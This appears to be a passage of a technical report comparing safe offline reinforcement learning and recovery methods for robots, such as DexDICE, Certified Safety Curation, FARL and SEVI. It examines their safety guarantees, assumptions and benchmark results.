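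Some methods also perform much worse when failures are removed from the data. Li and colleagues removed the falls from the hopper's medium-replay log but kept the true reward. ATAC's score barely changed, from 101.5 to 99.4, but CQL's fell from 79.7 to 4.4 and IQL's from 61.0 to 6.1. They suggest that training may become less stable without the signals that mark the end of an episode. For a designer using a CQL-based correction method, the seemingly easy step of filtering out falls might therefore make the robot perform much worse.

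After unsafe states are removed, the remaining data must also support a policy that reaches the goal. If every logged route to a goal passes through the same unsafe doorway, deleting the doorway leaves two disconnected sets of safe states. Nobody can detect this by inspecting states one at a time, because it depends on which actions connect them.

### Testing the corollary on safety tasks

The researchers tested the filter on 16 SafetyGymnasium logs from the DSRL benchmark. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with no other safety mechanism.

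ATAC stayed within the average cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised method for each task stayed within it on 7. So a simple filter did about as well as methods that used the full log and knew the limit.

These results are not good evidence for the corollary, which says that the policy should visit only safe states. In all 32 combinations of method and task, the policy incurred some cost, although its training data contained none. Average costs ranged from about 17 to about 205 units, against a limit of about 34 per episode. Part of the reason is that the researchers selected the settings with the highest reward among those within the limit, so a lower cost may have been possible. But the policies clearly left the filtered data often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays in the data.

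### What a return to the data requires

The corollary concerns a policy that starts in the data and stays there, so it does not cover state correction, which begins after something has pushed the robot out of the data.

Suppose the hopper's log contains many topples, but the designer has deleted the falls that ended them. Both conditions of the corollary hold, since every remaining posture is upright and a steady walker can stay in the log. A pessimistic policy that starts from a normal posture should never enter a topple. But a shove can leave the robot just outside the log, next to the middle of a recorded topple. If a correction method then returns it to the nearest logged posture, it puts the robot into that topple, and the robot falls.

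In this case the shove determines where the robot re-enters the data, so one good path through the log isn't enough. State correction needs the stricter condition that Li and colleagues were glad to avoid. A return to the data guarantees safety if:

- the data contain no failure states,
- some policy can stay in the data forever from *every* state the correction might return to,
- the trained policy actually does so, and
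- the robot doesn't fail on the way back.

A robot never fails if it returns to the data without failing and then stays there, provided the data contains no failure states. Staying in the data rules out dead-ends, because a robot in a dead-end must eventually fail and so leave the data. In control theory terms, every state that the correction can return to must lie inside the viability kernel.

None of these conditions involves density or value, so a state can meet or fail them whether it appears in the log once or a thousand times. They are also hard to meet. For the second, a designer with a mixed log would have to find and remove its dead ends, including those that look like ordinary steps.

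### Starting from data known to be safe

Collecting safe data in the first place may be easier. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses separate demonstrations for safety and performance. One set comes from cautious operators who follow the safety rules but may be slow, and the other from operators who do the task well but may break the rules. A larger, unlabelled set shows how the system moves in general. None of the data has reward or cost labels.

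DexDICE looks for a policy that imitates the fast operators as closely as possible without leaving the support of the cautious ones:

minimise KL( d_π ‖ d_P ), subject to supp(d_π) ⊆ supp(d_S)

Here d_π describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and d_P and d_S are the same quantities for the fast (performant) and safe demonstrations. This is a support constraint, so it doesn't matter how often a state and action appear in the demonstrations, as long as they appear. If a cautious operator usually takes the long way round a warehouse but occasionally uses the direct corridor, the policy may use the corridor every time.

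To estimate the safe support, the method trains a classifier to tell safe demonstrations from unlabelled data and accepts any state-action pair that scores above a threshold. It sets the threshold to reject less than a chosen share κ of the safe demonstrations, 1% in the main experiments.

The two sets of demonstrations must share some states and actions, or the problem has no usable solution. If the safe set covers everything, the constraint does nothing.

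### What DexDICE guarantees

Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an ideal policy confined to the estimated support never enters the unsafe region. The unsafe region, in this theorem, means everything in the unlabelled data that lies outside the support of the safe demonstrations. The proof needs the classifier's error to be small everywhere, and it needs κ to be large enough:

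κ > κ₀ + √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

κ₀ is the share of safe data that even a perfect classifier would score as borderline, and n is the number of safe state-action pairs, which the theorem treats as independent draws. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n has to exceed about 18,400 even if κ₀ is zero. The benchmark experiments used ten safe demonstrations per task. At 1,000 steps each, these would supply 10,000 pairs, and consecutive steps are far from independent. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of what happens with plenty of data than as a certificate for the trained policies.

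A further assumption, which the authors call pointwise soundness, connects support to safety. It requires every state-action pair in the safe demonstrations to be safe in the real environment. Without it, they write, "the guarantee concerns support agreement only". The mathematics can show that a policy stays where the cautious operators went, but someone must establish separately that those places are safe.

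The paper's benchmark doesn't always meet this assumption. Seo and colleagues counted a DSRL episode as safe if its total cost stayed below a threshold of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. With a threshold of 40, an episode with a cost of 39 would count as a safe demonstration, and its unsafe steps would become part of the "safe" support.

### What DexDICE achieved

The researchers tested DexDICE on 38 tasks. The most informative comparison is with DemoDICE-S, which also imitates the fast demonstrations but penalises any difference in *frequency* from the safe ones, which is in effect a density constraint. The last column shows plain imitation of the fast demonstrations.

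| | DexDICE | DemoDICE-S | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the cost limit | 31 | 32 | 5 |
| Tasks with the best return among safe methods (ties included) | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Mean return, SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Mean return, Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Mean return, MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

The support constraint let the policies earn more reward than the density constraint did, at about the same level of safety, because they no longer had to act slowly as often as the cautious operators did. Both methods were far safer than plain imitation, which suggests that the source of the data mattered more for safety than the form of the constraint.

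Li and colleagues' filter failed on all four Circle tasks, where the path with the highest reward crosses a boundary, possibly because deleting the steps that incurred a cost left too few complete paths for a policy to follow. By the paper's count, at most 28% of episodes in three of the Circle logs stayed within the cost limit that Seo and colleagues used, a lower share than in any of the other 12 logs.

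DexDICE also ran on a real wheeled robot, which had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person drove the robot by joystick to record ten fast runs, ten cautious runs and 94 others. The trained policy reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and took 17 seconds on average. A policy that imitated only the cautious runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

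### A policy trained on safe data can still leave them

Training a policy on data that someone considers safe doesn't ensure that the policy stays in safe states. The policy that imitated only the cautious runs was too close to an obstacle in 3.8% of its time steps.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, discuss this problem directly. They note that the usual constraints in offline reinforcement learning "do not imply safety", because the log may contain unsafe states and the policy may leave the safe ones. Their method begins with a behaviour policy, π_b, which they assume keeps the system inside a known safe set. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough to explore that set. The method then learns Q-values while penalising departures from π_b. When there is a finite list of actions, the resulting policy is:

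π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/λ ) / Z(s)

This resembles the policy that follows from SCAS's target, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Both policies take only actions that π_b might take. If π_b keeps the system safe whichever of its possible actions it picks, both policies are safe too.

Such a π_b is hard to get. One option in the paper is to fit a policy to a dataset with no unsafe states by making the logged actions as probable as possible. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee safety when the policy runs, because the fitted policy may give some probability to leaving the safe data. They therefore use the fitted policy only as a constraint while training on the safe dataset, and they call the assumption that π_b stays in the safe set "primarily conceptual".

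A fitted policy often draws its actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability. Suppose that only actions more than three standard deviations from the average lie outside the safe data. The policy picks such an action on 0.27% of steps, so over 1,000 steps it has a 93% chance of doing so at least once. Most of these actions may be harmless, but the exact guarantee no longer applies because it requires that the policy never take them.

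DexDICE's trained policy has the same weakness. Seo and colleagues reduce it by replacing each proposed action with one inside the estimated safe support. This fails if the robot reaches a state for which the safe demonstrations contain no action.

Lim and colleagues' other option is to write π_b by hand, using rules or a conventional controller. An engineer can sometimes prove that such a controller keeps a system inside a given region, so the assumption would rest on that proof rather than on the log. But for complicated systems, Lim and colleagues train a network to imitate the controller, and a proof about the controller doesn't automatically cover the network.

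## Can safety labels supply a better target than familiarity?

A log of states, actions and rewards doesn't record which states are safe, so someone has to add that information. Researchers have used it to clean the log before a policy learns from it, and to train a recovery policy that moves toward states with low predicted risk rather than familiar ones.

### Cleaning the log

Haroon and Fleming designed Certified Safety Curation for supervisors who can't put a cost on every step but can say which of two short clips looks safer. It has five steps:

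1. **Compare clips.** The supervisor judges 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. A network V learns to give each state a number, so that the safer clip in each pair has the higher total.
2. **Score episodes.** Each episode's score is the average of V over its states.
3. **Label a sample.** The method draws 200 episodes at random, and the supervisor says whether each one went over its cost budget.
4. **Set a threshold.** The method tests the top-scoring 15% of episodes against those labels, then the top 20%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failed test and keeps the last selection that passed.
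5. **Imitate.** A policy copies the actions in the selected episodes.

The first step uses a standard model of comparisons:

P(clip A is safer than clip B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ΣV over A − ΣV over B]))

If the totals differ by 2, for example, the model gives the higher clip an 88% chance of being the safer one.

In the fourth step, the target is a selection in which at most 25% of episodes are unsafe, meaning over budget. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%. The test calculates the chance of seeing so few unsafe episodes among those 30 if the true share were above 25%, and the selection passes if that chance is at most 10%. With 30 labels, it passes only if at most four episodes are unsafe.

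If even the top 15% fails, the method still returns a cautious selection and trains a policy on it, but reports the selection as uncertified.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is:

P( the method certifies a selection S, and more than a share α of S is unsafe ) ≤ δ

In the main experiments, α is 0.25 and δ is 0.1. Over many random draws of the 200 labelled episodes, the method would certify a selection that breaks the 25% limit in at most one draw in ten.

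Even so, more than one certificate in ten can be wrong. When Haroon and Fleming simulated 6,000 draws for a four-legged robot, the method issued only 25 certificates, and all 25 were wrong. For one navigation task, it issued 3,891, of which about 7% were wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence on a task where the method almost never issues one.

The guarantee covers only the training set, so it doesn't limit how far the policy deviates from the episodes it imitates. A certified set may also contain many unsafe episodes, and even its "safe" episodes may include some harm.

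### How the policies did

The method kept average cost within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, although it issued certificates on only four. Imitating all the truly safe episodes and no others also met the budget on 12, but that requires a label on every episode.

Selections of similar size chosen in other ways did much worse. Random selection went over budget on 14 of the 15 tasks, and selection by highest reward did so on all 15. On 12 tasks, choosing by reward led to higher costs than choosing at random. This is evidence against corrections that use reward value as a stand-in for safety, at least on logs like these.

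On two of the three tasks where the method failed, one involving buttons and one a circular path, the log itself seems to be the problem. Policies that imitated only the truly safe episodes still had average costs of 32.9 and 44.2, above the budget of 25, even though no selection by safety label could have given them better episodes.

The third failure was on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. Unsafe episodes made up 14.5% of the selection, well below the 25% target, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. The method had not certified this selection. A larger selection based on the same scores had a higher share of unsafe episodes, but it reduced the average cost to about 15. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the smaller selection had left out data the policy needed.

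The invented robot log shows another way for a clean training set to produce an unsafe policy. A policy that imitates the episodes left after every fall is deleted will still stumble about 19% of the time. If the seven logged recoveries were luck, nine in ten of those stumbles will end in a fall, so the policy will fall in about 17% of episodes even though its training set contains no falls. That is far better than 63%, but a reader told that the training set is "0% unsafe" could expect no falls.

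Average cost also hides some bad episodes. Pooling the 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming found with 90% confidence that at most 22.4% of episodes went over budget. The upper bound for imitating the whole log was 62.7%.

The benchmark's cost function supplied all the comparisons and labels, so nobody yet knows how well people would provide them. The comparisons may matter less than they seem to, since a classifier trained on the 200 labels alone stayed within budget on 11 tasks. The main benefit of using comparisons is that the labels can be kept for checking the selection.

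A cleaned log can also help other learners. CDT, the sequence model that takes a desired cost as an input, stayed within budget in all 36 runs when trained on certified selections from the logs of four tasks. When trained on the full logs, it went over budget on two of the four. A state-correction method could presumably use the same selections as its targets, though this is untested.

### Why exact safety values were not enough

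Certified Safety Curation keeps or rejects whole episodes. An alternative is to keep the entire log and use advantage-weighted regression to give safer steps more weight. Haroon and Fleming tested this with exact safety values taken from the benchmark's costs, so estimation error could not explain a poor result.

The experiments used two exact values. One counts only the current step's cost, and the other counts all later costs with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows average costs for two running robots with speed limits, each with a budget of 20.

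| Value used to weight single steps | Cheetah | Ant (four-legged) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of the whole log) | 106 | 175 |
| Exact, current cost | 235 | 169 |
| Exact, discounted future cost | 297 | 251 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0 | 0 |

Haroon and Fleming attribute the failure to how avoidance works. A car avoids an obstacle by braking, steering around it and straightening up, and these moves are safe only together. Single-step weights can favour the steering from one episode and the speed from another.

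The method in the last row complicates this explanation because it uses the same kind of single-step weights but stays within budget. One advantage of the learned value is that it falls before a violation happens, which gives the policy some warning. However, this safety reduced the cheetah's reward to 544, compared with 2,596 for plain imitation.

The exact values may also have failed here for a simpler reason: the value barely changes from step to step when a robot speeds throughout an episode. If the weights depend on that change, the robot's steps get ordinary weight. SCAS likewise gives ordinary weight to the steps of a robot in a dead-end.

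The navigation tasks are better evidence for the paper's explanation. On two of them, none of nine single-step configurations met the budget, whichever value they used. On a third, five of eleven did. Selecting whole episodes worked on all three. In another test, the researchers added single-step weights to policies trained on truly safe episodes. Seven of these policies had been within budget, and the weights pushed five of them over it.

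### The corridor proof

Haroon and Fleming also prove that single-step weights must fail in one invented case. A robot moves down a corridor of T steps. At each step it can act safely or riskily, and both actions take it to the same next position. A single risky action exceeds the budget.

Suppose a fifth of the logged episodes come from an expert who always acts safely. In the rest, the robot acts safely 70% of the time, independently at each step. The overall share of safe actions is then:

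p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

If safe actions get W times the weight of risky ones, the trained policy acts safely at each step with probability:

p′ = pW / (pW + 1 − p)

Its chance of getting through the corridor without a risky action is p′ᵀ.

| Training method | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting (W = 1) | 6% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| W = 20 | 86% | 21% | Almost 0% |
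| W = 400 | 99% | 92% | 45% |
| Imitating only the fully safe episodes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A larger weight W helps, but the weight required grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. A 99% chance over 1,000 steps requires a W of about 31,000. Both actions lead to the same state, so a value that depends only on the state makes W equal to 1 and produces no preference between them. Selecting whole episodes requires only that the log contain some fully safe ones.

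The proof is correct, but it covers less than the car example suggests. The corridor doesn't require several moves in combination. The policy fails because it draws its actions at random, and small chances of a risky action add up. A policy that always took its most probable action would be safe even with W = 1, since 76% of logged actions are safe. The policies in the benchmark tests used their average action instead of a random draw, so the corridor can't fully explain those results.

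### How far this bears on SCAS

SCAS also weights single logged transitions, and its value estimate is its only information about whether a transition came from an episode that ended well or badly. The oracle test is therefore a reason for caution about SCAS.

SCAS differs from the tested method in at least three ways, though:

- **Its values come from reward.** The oracle test used exact *safety* values, which SCAS doesn't have.
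- **It doesn't copy logged actions.** It aims for logged next states, so it can learn a new action for reaching one.
- **Its policy is deterministic.** Mao and colleagues chose a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so random slips can't build up as they do in the corridor.

SCAS has a different weakness in the corridor, where the safe and risky actions lead to the same state. Its correction term compares only states, so it would score both actions equally, and the choice would depend on the part of the objective that maximises Q. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because in most physical tasks harm shows up in the state, for example as excess speed or a collision.

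The clearest implication of the oracle test is that adding a cost value to the SCAS weights may not be enough, even if that value is exact. The test doesn't prove that SCAS would fail on safety tasks, and the proposal to add a cost value needs its own test.

### Failure-Aware RL: predict trouble, then hand over control

The second approach leaves the log unchanged and builds a separate recovery policy. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a robot on demonstrations and then let it keep learning by trial and error. Their method, FARL, is meant to prevent failures that would need a person to step in, such as pushing an object out of reach or breaking something fragile.

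FARL trains three parts before the robot starts practising:

- A task policy learns from demonstrations of the job.
- A world model learns from task and failure demonstrations. It predicts what an action will lead to and whether it will violate a safety constraint.
- A recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to avoid or escape from near-failures.

During practice, the task policy proposes an action and the world model simulates the next H steps. It adds up the predicted violations, with later ones counting for less:

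C_H = c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᴴc_H

The recovery policy takes over when the total predicted harm exceeds a threshold, so even the most familiar states in the log can trigger it.

This requires a lot of failure data. For each simulated task, the researchers used 120 recovery trajectories and between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions from failing runs, which they produced by adding noise to the trained policy's actions. For each task on a real robot arm, they recorded 40 to 80 trajectories of each of the three kinds by remote control, which took 30 to 60 minutes in total. For the failure demonstrations, someone deliberately steered the robot into failure.

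In simulation, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than the same learning method without failure prediction. It still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task over a million steps of practice. On the real arm, the number of failing steps fell by 73.1% across three tasks, which could reflect shorter failures as well as fewer failed episodes.

Two substitutions suggest that FARL's world model and recovery policy both help prevent failures. Replacing the world model with a simpler risk estimate raised the number of failed episodes in a ball-kicking task from 879 to 1,687. Replacing the recovery policy instead, with planning inside the world model, raised it to 2,023. FARL also had the fewest failures in the other three tasks, but in one of them the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

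The paper includes a theorem about how much the task policy improves, but it assumes that the recovery policy offers a safe action with high probability in *every* state. No action is safe in a dead end, so the theorem does not cover dead ends, the case that matters most here.

### SEVI: separate the trigger from the destination

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, also hand control to a recovery policy during practice, but their trigger has two parts. A network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation, along with how much evidence supports that estimate. The risk follows the rule:

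Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the step violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy takes over if:

risk ≥ τ_risk, *or* uncertainty ≥ τ_unc

The recovery policy learns offline from demonstrations that start near failure and end in less risky states. Its reward is the negative of the predicted risk, so its target doesn't depend on how often a state appears in the log. Familiarity still matters because high uncertainty, which often means an unfamiliar situation, can trigger a recovery, and because an imitation term keeps the recovery actions close to those in the demonstrations.

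SEVI requires a label for when each failed run first went wrong. In simulation, software detects that moment from signals such as a dropped object, while on the real robot a person marks it. The method also used 150 recovery trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for the real one, plus 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds.

The table shows the average number of unsafe events during training. In the real-robot task, an arm plugged in a USB connector, practising with each method for three three-hour sessions.

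| Method | Removing a block from a stack | Moving a nut onto a peg | USB insertion (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Recovery with an ordinary risk estimate | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI, risk trigger only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

With the full trigger, the robot also completed the USB task more often, in 83% of final tests against 71% without recovery.

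All three recovery methods in the table use the same recovery policy, so comparing them gives good evidence for the combined trigger but doesn't test whether low-risk states are a better destination than familiar ones. Neither FARL nor SEVI compares its recovery policy with SDC, OSR, DASP or SCAS.

Unfamiliarity, as measured by uncertainty, added useful information to the risk signal but was a weaker warning sign by itself. Across the three tasks, the combined trigger had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone, which means that using uncertainty alone led to about 11% more unsafe events than using risk alone.

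A further experiment suggests why. Shithil and Liu recorded the real robot getting stuck in a narrow gap between two ports, then trained the critic on 20, 100 or 200 of these failures. The critic's uncertainty in that region fell steadily as the number of failures rose, because the gap had become more familiar even though it was no safer. A trigger based only on uncertainty would therefore be less likely to intervene there as the log gained more failures, whereas a risk estimate based on the same failures can identify the danger.

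SEVI's risk estimate discounts later violations, so even an exact estimate would reach the USB threshold of 0.65 at most 42 steps before a violation, or about four seconds on that robot. If failure became unavoidable earlier than that, the warning would come too late.

The critic also misses many failures when conditions change. It detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but 57% with new objects and cable layouts around the USB socket. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI offers no formal guarantee against violations.

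### Low risk for which policy?

A low-risk destination helps only if the robot can reach it. Risk under the task policy doesn't determine whether it can, since the task policy might fail where a recovery policy would succeed.

Zheng, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion*, estimate recoverability directly. Their simulated four-legged robot runs towards an obstacle and plans only 0.2 seconds ahead. A short path can be clear of the obstacle and still end with the robot too close and too fast to avoid it. The planner therefore scores the end of each path by the worst clearance the robot would have if a fixed recovery policy took over:

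V_rec(x) = lowest value of h(x₀), h(x₁), h(x₂), … under the recovery policy

Here h is the distance to the obstacle minus a 2-centimetre margin. If V_rec is zero or more, the recovery policy can keep the robot clear of the obstacle from then on. This is very close to this report's definition of a safe state, except that it requires one particular policy to work rather than "some available policy". A negative V_rec therefore doesn't prove that the robot is in a dead end, because a different policy might keep it clear.

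The robot had no collisions in 50 trials, while a standard planner that planned one second ahead collided in 58%. The robot's true collision rate could still be almost 6%, and its planner relies on a network's estimate of V_rec. But the result suggests that checking whether recovery is possible can prevent more collisions than planning further ahead.

### What each method must be told

Value-blind correction needs no information about safety, and SCAS needs only rewards. The methods in this section avoid some of the mistakes of those two approaches because a person or a simulator supplies additional information.

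| Method | What it must be told about safety |
|---|---|
| Certified Safety Curation | 1,000 comparisons of clips and 200 yes-or-no labels per task |
| FARL | Which steps are failures, with demonstrations of both failure and recovery |
| SEVI | When each failed run went wrong, with recovery demonstrations and 100 labelled runs for the thresholds |
| Zheng and colleagues' planner | Obstacle positions, a clearance margin, a simulator and a recovery policy |

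*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) assumes even more, since the designer specifies a safe region around an upright posture and supplies a working recovery controller. Three simulated robots then fell between 21 and 255 times less often in training than with a standard learning method. Yet on one of them, 8.7% of recovery attempts still ended in a fall, so specifying a safe region doesn't ensure that the robot can return to it.

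The safety labels that are easiest to collect give the least control over how a policy behaves after a disturbance. Certified Safety Curation needs only simple judgements about existing episodes, but it doesn't train recovery, so a shove can still push its policy into states it wasn't trained on. FARL and SEVI do train recovery, but they need demonstrations that come close to failure. These are easy to record with a plastic puck and harder with an expensive robot. They can't be staged with patients, so a medical method has to learn from deaths already in the records.
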